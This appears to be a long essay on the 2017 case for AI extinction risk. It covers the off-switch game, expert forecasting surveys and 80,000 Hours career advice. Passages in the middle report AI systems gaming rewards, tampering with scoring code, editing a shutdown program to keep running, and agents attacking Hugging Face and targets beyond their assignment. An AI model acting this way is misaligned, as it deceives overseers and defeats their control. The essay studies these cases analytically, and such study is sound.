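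This reasoning applies to real machines only to the extent that they care about what happens in the future and can consider a wide range of actions. An ordinary chess program only searches for good moves and cannot consider whether someone might unplug it. Omohundro thought that almost every sufficiently powerful system would end up as the dangerous sort, and his argument came from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money on every trip. Omohundro argued that a machine that could improve itself would have reason to remove such faults, and would come to act as though it were maximising a single consistent goal.

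Bostrom was more cautious. He pointed out that an agent with some inconsistent beliefs may lose very little by them if nobody is trying to exploit it, and that consistency takes effort. He also admitted that other powerful machines would complicate the case for grabbing resources, in ways nobody yet understood. So the claim about "almost any goal" is too strong if it is meant to cover almost any system people might build, but it is more convincing for machines that plan far ahead, face little opposition and can easily get more resources.

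### A boat that never finished the race

The difficulty of specifying goals is the premise that already had experimental evidence in 2017. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually does more of whatever earns it reward. Here the reward was the game's score.

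People who play CoastRunners understand that the goal is to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for making progress. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the course, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

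The program did what it was rewarded for. As DeepMind (2020) later explained, rewarding a program for steps along the way can change which strategy is best, and because this game gave points for targets, the best strategy was to go in circles. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The score was easy to use and roughly matched what they wanted, like the measures people use when they set goals for each other, but the program was good at finding a way to score well without finishing.

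A more careful designer could certainly have avoided this in one game, because it is easy to add points for finishing once someone has seen the boat circling. But the designer also has to foresee the next problem. CHAI (2017), Russell's centre at Berkeley, summarised a paper he wrote with several colleagues on why this is hard. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it works in those. Then the machine meets a new kind of terrain, where the same reward leads to something nobody wanted. They proposed that a machine should treat its stated reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

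A stand-in reward can be called safe if a machine can never get more of it while doing worse by the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, from 2022, proves that if a machine can choose from every possible strategy, including ones that involve chance, no stand-in is safe unless either the stand-in or the true reward is constant, and so gives no guidance. Safe stand-ins do exist when the machine has a limited set of strategies. The theorem shows that there is nearly always some strategy that earns more of the stand-in reward while doing worse by the true goal, but it doesn't show how often a real system would find one or how much damage would follow.

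DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) measured such gaps. The researchers gave each program a visible reward and used a separate, hidden score to measure what they really wanted. Two standard learning programs became quite good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score in the environments where the two differed. The researchers had expected this, because neither program contained anything to deal with the problem.

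The example of the boat circling a lagoon supports only the fourth premise. The program was not aware that it was cheating, and its designers could turn it off. To conclude that AI could cause human extinction, a reader also has to believe that a much more capable machine with a similar fault would stop its designers from turning it off.

### The off-switch game

Russell summed up Omohundro's argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only aim is to bring coffee has a reason to protect its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, asked what sort of robot would leave the switch alone.

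In their model, a robot wants to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure whether she would like the action it is considering. It can act immediately without letting her decide, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot calculates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. If the robot is off, nothing happens, so the value is 0.

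| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 (chance 0.6) | If the action is worth −20 (chance 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell her and wait | +10, because she allows it | 0, because she presses the switch | 6 |

Acting gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human knows which case they are in and stops the bad one. Waiting is better by 6 than the next best choice, which is for the robot to switch itself off and get 0, so the robot keeps its off switch without a special rule about obedience.

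If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring to the human. Acting gives 10, and waiting also gives 10 if she always decides correctly. If she presses the switch by mistake, say one time in ten, waiting gives only 9, so by its own estimate the robot would do better to disable the switch. But the robot can be certain and still be wrong, and if the action is really worth −20, nobody can stop the robot from taking it.

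Most real cases would be somewhere in between. Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure the action is worth +10 and sees a 5 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 8.5 on average, and waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 9.5. But if she makes the wrong choice one time in ten, the value of waiting drops to 8.45, and the robot has a slight reason to go ahead without her. She has to be much more reliable here than in the original example because the robot is more confident. In that example, she could be wrong as often as two times in five and waiting would still be the best choice.

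The model assumes that the human knows, at least roughly, what the action is worth to her, and that her choice depends on it. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth −1 in the original example, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the child to have an off switch. They also studied a human who makes occasional mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called their assumptions about the human's errors and the robot's beliefs typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of errors and any beliefs.

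A robot that is more uncertain than it should be is also less useful, because it keeps asking about things it could have done by itself. This loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, so a company selling robots would feel some pressure to make them more confident. The model covers only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this in some other way, it might disable the switch first, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

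The game's biggest assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the human. Nobody knew how to build that into a powerful machine, and the game doesn't explain how. It does show that whether a machine resists shutdown depends on its design. This partly answers Omohundro, who had allowed that people could counteract the drives he described but made it sound very difficult.

Andrew Ng, one of the most prominent researchers in deep learning and then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". He explained further in an interview published as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively.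 He did not mind other people trying, and Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

The claim that nobody could do productive work yet was easier to check than the guess of hundreds of years, and by the end of 2017 it looked doubtful. The boat had shown a small version of the problem in an existing system, and researchers could run experiments on it. Some of the early work has held up better than the rest. RLHF came into wide use, but the robot in the off-switch game keeps an explicit set of probabilities about what its owner wants, and today's language models aren't built that way. So Ng had a point that it's hard to do useful theory for machines nobody has designed yet.

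### Whether people would get a second chance

Engineers usually make things safe by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If that works for AI, the first four premises lead only to a series of damaging accidents that humanity survives. The argument for extinction risk therefore needs at least one mistake that people can't correct afterwards.

Bostrom's reasons for expecting a catastrophe follow from his list of intermediate goals. A machine that protects its final goal will resist attempts to change that goal. The first superintelligence might also gain such a lead that no one could oppose it, and people would be a possible threat to it and a source of raw materials. This part of the argument is the hardest to check because it is about a machine that doesn't exist.

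Rodney Brooks thought the argument for AI extinction risk read like a film plot. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, complained of "hysteria" about the subject. MIT Technology Review published a shorter version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, which reached a wider audience. One of the seven errors he describes is to imagine the world unchanged except for a single new invention. Brooks argued that a series of less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before any superintelligence that wanted to get rid of us. People would gain plenty of experience with these earlier machines, and would change both the machines and the world along the way.

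Brooks also thought that people in AI underestimate how slowly new technology spreads. The US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s. Factories everywhere ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and he had seen factories that still used a version of Windows from 1990.

Slow progress would help a lot if the early failures were like the later ones. But Bostrom's pi machine behaves well for as long as it is weak, so a company could fix every fault it saw and still be wrong about what the system would do in a stronger position. The example of old factory equipment gives little reassurance either, since Brooks himself noted that companies can release new software at almost no cost. A machine could do harm through email, banks and computer networks without anyone first replacing old equipment such as bombers.

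Brooks also complained that people talked about superintelligence as if it were magic, with no limits, and that nobody can refute such an argument. If someone had handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he could not have guessed how it worked, and so he could not have guessed its limits. He might have expected it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks was right about a lot of popular writing, which assumes that a superintelligent machine can get past every obstacle. But the fifth premise only needs a machine that is better than its opponents at planning, persuading and breaking into computers, and that has had time to prepare.

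### What AI systems have done since

There is much more evidence now than in 2017, though it bears on some of the five premises far more than others. Machines have overtaken people in more kinds of thinking. Brooks wrote that a computer able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee had "no chance" of saying what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. Ordinary chatbots now answer questions like these. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Progress has been uneven across kinds of thinking, much as the Princeton post predicted.

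The evidence that goals are hard to specify is now strong. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests how capable AI systems are, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which described models that cheated on METR's tests, for example by tampering with the code that measured their results. When METR asked them about it, the models could say that this was not what the user wanted. Unlike the boat, which had no way of knowing that it was meant to finish the race, these systems could describe the intended goal and still pursued the score. This is an example of orthogonality, though in a much weaker form than Bostrom's.

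The most serious case so far came a year later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its report in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

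This looks like the boat's mistake, made by far more capable agents. It also resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other people's machines to help with its task. But OpenAI had assigned these agents to hacking, so the incident is weaker evidence of what an agent with a peaceful job would do. And if METR was right about the motive, the agents were trying to do well in a test, not to survive it or gain power for later.

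The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's report of September 2026. In this test, the newer and more capable model was worse at staying within its limits, but two models are too few to show a trend.

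There is also some direct evidence that AI models resist shutdown. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave language models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, altered the shutdown program so that they could continue. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, but training could also explain it. Companies train models to complete tasks and get past obstacles, and the models may have treated the shutdown program as another one. o3 interfered much less often when Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

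Two parts of the argument remain untested. No one has observed a system that is better than people at nearly everything, so nobody knows whether its goals would be close enough to ours. No AI system has yet made a mistake that people couldn't stop. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on the 16th. On the 20th, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. That was soon enough in this case, although the agents had finished a week earlier.

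## How soon did the writers of 2017 expect human-level AI?

Someone who accepts every premise of the argument for AI extinction risk might still choose another career if they expect dangerous AI to be a century away. Later researchers would know far more about how it works, and a young person might do more good by working on something urgent now. But if dangerous AI is fifteen years away, the people who will have to make it safe are already deciding what to study.

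Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky, who set out the argument for AI extinction risk most carefully, thought that nobody could predict with much precision when human-level AI would arrive, and that people should start working on the safety problem well in advance. Readers who wanted a numerical estimate usually had to get it from surveys of AI researchers.

### What 352 researchers expected

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published the most detailed of these surveys, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) answered. The responses came in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

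People with strong views about the future of AI may be keener to fill in a survey about it. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues kept the survey to about twelve minutes, paid people to complete it and left its subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a sample of people who didn't answer, and found that respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field. These differences probably had little effect on the forecasts, because neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a respondent expected human-level AI.

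The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which would exist once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a more demanding standard than the one Müller and Bostrom used in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where they asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

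Each respondent gave three estimates, for instance the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such machines. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent after nine years, in 2025, and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061. A student who was 22 in 2017 would be 30 in 2025 and 66 in 2061. The small chance of an early arrival may matter more for a career choice than the even chance of a late one, because the fewest people would be prepared if the machines came early.

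Researchers disagreed widely. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. The overall estimate of 2061 is hard to treat as expert knowledge when the experts' answers differed so much by where they went to university.

### How far the wording moved the answers

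Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about jobs instead of tasks: when would all occupations be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers? They put the chance at 10 per cent after 20 years and at 50 per cent only after 122 years.

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Yet the two predicted dates were 77 years apart. Slow adoption can't properly explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Perhaps the word "occupations" made people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or AI researcher, and everything difficult about them. They may also have considered adoption anyway.

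A subtler change in the wording also affected the dates. Some people were asked to name the year by which an event would be, say, 50 per cent likely, and others to give its probability by a fixed year. A regression in the paper implies that the people who named years expected high-level machine intelligence about 30 per cent sooner, although the two questions are logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues didn't know which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

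The method of combining answers also matters. Averaging respondents' curves gives 20 years for a 10 per cent chance of full automation, but the median respondent's own answer was 50 years. The average is earlier because a minority thought automation might happen very soon. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, later examined these choices for the whole series of surveys. Any single year quoted from the surveys depends on several such choices of method.

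### What they thought of the danger

Respondents also estimated how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. The median probability was 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome, 25 per cent for a good one, 10 per cent for a bad one and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one. The 5 per cent includes other disasters besides human extinction, which the survey gave as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and it applies only if high-level machine intelligence is developed.

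Two less famous results from the survey are more relevant to careers. The survey included an excerpt from Russell's argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, and 70 per cent of respondents thought the problem he described was at least moderately important. But 63 per cent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable.

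### Etzioni's poll

Researchers had argued publicly about such surveys before Grace and colleagues published theirs. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Oren Etzioni thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people, and in September 2016 he published his own poll in the MIT Technology Review article *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

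Etzioni had asked fellows of AI's main professional association when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", and 25 per cent said "never".

Russell was among those who chose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had also worked on the Grace survey, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The poll had asked when superintelligence would come, but Etzioni's headline was about whether it was a threat. Dafoe and Russell argued that *Superintelligence* was influential because it clearly explained why such machines could be dangerous, and that Bostrom's case didn't depend on an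 early date.

They also compared the two polls and found similar results, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The dates make this clear. Twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have to tick "more than 25 years", as would someone who expected it in 2500. Etzioni apologised, and the magazine printed his response below theirs.

The quarter who answered "never" disagreed with Bostrom because they rejected his first premise. For the rest, the argument was mostly about when to start safety work. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, which made it a legitimate concern but not an urgent one. Whether that timescale is a reason to wait depends on how long the safety work takes, which neither poll covered.

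### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues against an assumption many people held at the time, that they could wait for clearer signs of human-level AI. It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Only 10 per cent did when they were with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight failed to report it, even when the smoke made them cough.

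Most fire alarms are false, so smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm. Yudkowsky concluded that an alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought no event would do this for general AI, and that people who said they were waiting for one were really waiting for permission to act.

He then argued that experts often can't see a breakthrough coming, even their own. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one.

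Yudkowsky had also tested some AI researchers at a conference where a panel agreed that general AI was far off. He asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident no machine would do within two years. After a silence, one suggested that no program would get 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The forecast was narrowly right, as programs passed 90 per cent during 2019.

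MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted the essay's conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or fail to act until it is too late to help much. Yudkowsky said he was not claiming that general AI was close. He thought people would feel about as uncertain as they did in 2017 until almost the end.

A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite history, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's examples, which were two technologies that arrived sooner than expected. It weakens his main claim less, because forecasts that have been wrong in both directions are a poor source of warnings. But the essay also gives no reason to expect general AI early, and a person choosing a career needs some idea of how likely that is.

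A bigger problem with the smoke comparison is that Latané and Darley's students could all see the smoke, while AI researchers disagreed about whether there was any. If the researchers stayed quiet mainly because they were afraid of looking foolish, they should have sounded more worried in private. But Grace and colleagues' survey was confidential, and most respondents still thought the problem could wait. Embarrassment alone doesn't explain that opinion, though they may have absorbed it from colleagues.

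In 2020, Etzioni gave a different answer to the essay's central question in an article about how to tell whether AI is about to destroy civilisation. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he proposed a set of warning signs, which he called "canaries". They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that could formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. The post objected that by the time AI doctors were in ordinary use, engineers would already have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem. AI had in fact passed the Winograd test in 2019, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

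### How the forecasts turned out

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks, so some of their respondents' forecasts can be checked. No one seems to have published a full scorecard, and it is often debatable whether a machine has met a task's exact description, but the results are fairly clear for these eight tasks.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | People were still better in 2019 |
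| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, though not in a tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do this in 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games | 2025 | A DeepMind program beat the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
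| Write a history essay that would get high grades at school | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 |
| Routinely produce and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Partly met in 2026 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which reports on a follow-up survey from 2019, already cites the poker and Atari results. The mathematics results are much more recent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem. A machine has thus done much of this task 33 years ahead of the forecast, although the survey's description also required it to think of the theorems itself.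 The Next Web also quotes OpenAI's warning that results without a formal check could contain errors.

A forecast for 2050 can already be proved too late, but not yet too early, so the six tasks forecast for 2026 or sooner are a fairer test of whether the researchers of 2016 were far too cautious. Machines did four of the six between about one and five years early. They missed the date for the other two, and the laundry forecast was wrong because the respondents expected too much of robots. The survey was roughly right about games, but its dates for writing and mathematics were much too late.

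### What later surveys found

AI Impacts, which Grace leads, has repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't belong in the series because it changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

| When researchers answered | Number of researchers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance that all occupations are automatable |
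|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved over the first six years. It then became 12 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, although AI Impacts had also begun to invite authors from more conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results in full.

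AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the answers date from December 2024, before most of the events that have alarmed people this year. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the response rate as 10 per cent, about half that of 2016. It adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its addresses.

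Every round of the survey has shown the odd gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs, and in 2024 it was still 56 years. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked what respondents to the 2023 survey thought would happen in between. Their forecasts implied that machines would do everything, including AI research, better and more cheaply than people, and that the world would somehow stay normal for two generations. Many respondents had probably not considered the two questions together, since AI Impacts gives different questions to different people. The gap still suggests that many researchers have no settled view of what human-level AI would mean.

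Estimates of the danger have risen too. In 2024 the median researcher saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent on the same question in 2023. The 5 per cent from 2016 is not directly comparable, because that question was about "extremely bad" outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the figures by noting that four differently worded questions in 2023 all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to one odd phrase. But this doesn't show that researchers are good at estimating such a probability, and there are no past human extinctions to check their estimates against.

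These results count against Yudkowsky's essay, since researchers did change their minds when they saw better machines. They agreed much less about what to do. According to Portfolio, the share of researchers who wanted more work on AI safety rose from 48 per cent in 2016 to 72 per cent in 2024. But when asked what pace of AI development would make them most hopeful, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than the current one and 34 per cent chose a slower one.

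A different survey, from spring 2026, covered a much narrower milestone, an AI model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an even chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. A model could pass this test and still fall far short of doing every task better than people, so these dates aren't directly comparable with those for high-level machine intelligence.

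## How did a worried reader get from an argument to a job?

By 2015 many of the people who went to 80,000 Hours for career coaching wanted to do research on AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, published that December, was for people who already accepted that AI was dangerous and wanted to know what to do next. It did not argue that case, which readers could find in *Superintelligence*, Urban's posts or two other introductions on a short reading list.

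80,000 Hours had asked leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies what they needed. Some organisations, especially those with strong university ties, had more trouble finding researchers they wanted to hire than raising money. A PhD was the natural next step, though some people could skip it. Candidates for technical work needed to be able to do well in a top-20 doctoral or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. Economists, historians and philosophers could also contribute, since some of the research was about forecasting and strategy.

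The work carried some professional risk, because the wider academic world did not yet respect the subject much. But anyone who gave it up could probably find a good job in the technology industry. Readers who still wanted to go ahead could ask 80,000 Hours for help by filling in a form.

### What one more person was worth

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced a full profile of the problem a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It put total funding for work on the risk at well under $10 million a year. It described research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics as the main opportunity.

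Many readers of the period would have met the argument in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017). Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, scored AI risk on the three factors the organisation used to compare problems and put it in the top tier.

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: how much is at stake | 15 out of 16 | A 1 to 10 per cent chance that machine intelligence causes a serious catastrophe within 100 years |
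| Neglectedness: how little others are doing | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability: how much extra effort would help | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1 per cent |

Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on the problem. Companies and governments were spending over 100 times as much on making AI more powerful as on the problem, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. He thought this made each newcomer more valuable, because nobody had yet made the easiest discoveries.

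His estimates imply a figure for what a single career might achieve, though he didn't work it out. If the catastrophe killed all 7.5 billion people then alive, a 1 per cent risk would mean an expected loss of 75 million lives. Cutting that risk by a hundredth would save 750,000 lives on average. If 100 extra people doubled the effort and so achieved that cut, each would save 7,500 lives on average, or 75,000 if the risk were 10 per cent.

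Almost no other career could offer as much. The calculation counts only people alive at the time, so it doesn't rely on Bostrom's guess about the far future. But it assumes that a "serious catastrophe" means everyone's death, though Wiblin did not say so.

The solvability estimate had the least evidence behind it. Wiblin wrote that nobody knew how fast progress on the problem could be. If doubling the effort did only a hundredth as much good as he guessed, each recruit's share at the lower risk would fall to 75 lives, which would still make it a very good career. But the total would be negative if the extra people made things worse, a possibility Wiblin took seriously in policy work. Someone who promoted the idea that AI gives a country a strategic advantage could help start an arms race, and poor analysis could discredit the field.

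Wiblin based his estimates partly on interviews. He named six of the people 80,000 Hours had spoken to, including Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn and MIRI's director, Nate Soares. All six worked on AI risk or funded such work. They knew the subject well, but they had already decided that it mattered, and several belonged to organisations that wanted to hire. For the date of human-level AI, Wiblin relied on a survey of 100 highly cited computer scientists, 29 of whom replied. More than half of those 29 thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2050.

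Some people in the field thought 1 to 10 per cent was too low. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote 80,000 Hours' replacement for the profile in 2022, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 10 per cent, the top of Wiblin's range.

Wiblin told a story about a drug company to show how a harmless goal could kill everyone. The company's algorithms have become so good at designing compounds that people no longer check the designs closely. The company sets the algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer, and they produce a pill that prevents it. Years later, when nearly everyone has taken the pill, it releases a poison. The algorithms had calculated that the surest way to stop people getting cancer was to kill them before they were old enough to develop it.

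The story is easier to remember than Bostrom's five intermediate goals, but Wiblin was less careful about what follows from it. He wrote that an intelligent system would of course seem obedient until it was certain that nobody could turn it off. Bostrom had argued only that some machines would behave this way.

### The reservations

Wiblin gave several reasons why a reader might disagree. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people gradually, and in so many places at once that no single machine or company could seize control. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning academic, doubted that anyone could make useful predictions so far ahead. Human-level AI might be hundreds of years away, and the methods used to build it might make today's safety research obsolete. The problem might also be too hard for extra research to make much difference.

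He replied that people buy fire insurance without being sure their house will burn down. He put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years at perhaps 10 per cent, and thought this was enough reason to start. If the solution needed a series of insights, each building on the last, an early start would help even if human-level AI took longer to arrive.

Insurance is a good comparison for society, since $10 million a year was a very small premium. It works less well for an individual reader, who commits a career and personally gets almost none of the benefit. Wiblin acknowledged part of this when he told readers that they might devote themselves to a problem that never appeared or turned out to be easy.

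The profile also described far more kinds of work than the 2016 announcement did. Besides technical research, Wiblin listed policy, support jobs, advocacy, and earning money to give away. About half the staff of a research organisation do something other than research, and he thought people underrated those jobs. He gave the example of Niel Bowerman, who studied physics at Oxford and planned to go into climate policy. After coming across the arguments about AI, Bowerman became assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute and helped it raise £3 million. 80,000 Hours chose this example because it had gone well, so it shows that the route existed but not how often it led to a job.

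Donating came last in the list because the field was shorter of researchers than of money. For readers who preferred to donate, Wiblin suggested the Long Term Future Fund first. He disclosed that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran the fund and that 80,000 Hours was part of the centre.

### Advice for people who couldn't code

80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* in June 2017. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* for *Futures* and now worked at Bostrom's institute, wrote it for people more interested in governments than in algorithms. Brundage (2017) divided the subject into issues that society already faced, such as driverless cars and biased algorithms, and issues that would arise with much more advanced AI. He estimated that less than 10 per cent of the work on AI policy dealt with the second kind.

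No established profession existed, so much of the guide covered preparing for jobs that might not exist yet. Brundage advised readers to learn enough about AI to hold a casual conversation with researchers at a conference, and to read about three AI papers a week. He said they could take a policy job on short-term issues to gain experience, even if they thought those issues mattered less. He also advised them to get to know people in the field, because organisations did not advertise every opening and much of the best analysis was unpublished.

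He also offered a simple test of suitability. The guide ended with a long list of books, talks and reports, and he thought it was probably a bad sign if all of them bored the reader. A reader who noticed a gap they could fill was in a much better position.

80,000 Hours launched its podcast that same week. Wiblin (2017) interviewed Brundage for the first episode, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. The show notes linked to the profile, the guide and an application for personal coaching, so a listener convinced by the interview could ask for advice straight away.

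The next step was to try the work. In an appendix to Brundage's guide, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy suggested that a self-directed person could spend between 50 and 500 hours, or up to about three months of full-time work, on a question in AI strategy to see whether they made any progress. He said that people who couldn't afford this might apply to a grant scheme within effective altruism. He also told readers to talk to as many people as possible who thought deeply about these issues. Brundage added that local effective altruism groups were a good place to practise some of the skills and find collaborators.

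A newcomer could therefore get quite far before anyone hired them. The people giving advice, money and jobs often knew each other, and sometimes they were the same people. Daniel Dewey, one of the first two technical safety researchers at Bostrom's institute, had become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and 80,000 Hours interviewed him for the 2017 profile. These connections made introductions easy, but they also meant that a newcomer who asked several people whether the career was a good idea might not be getting independent opinions.

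### Tasks that machine learning researchers recognised

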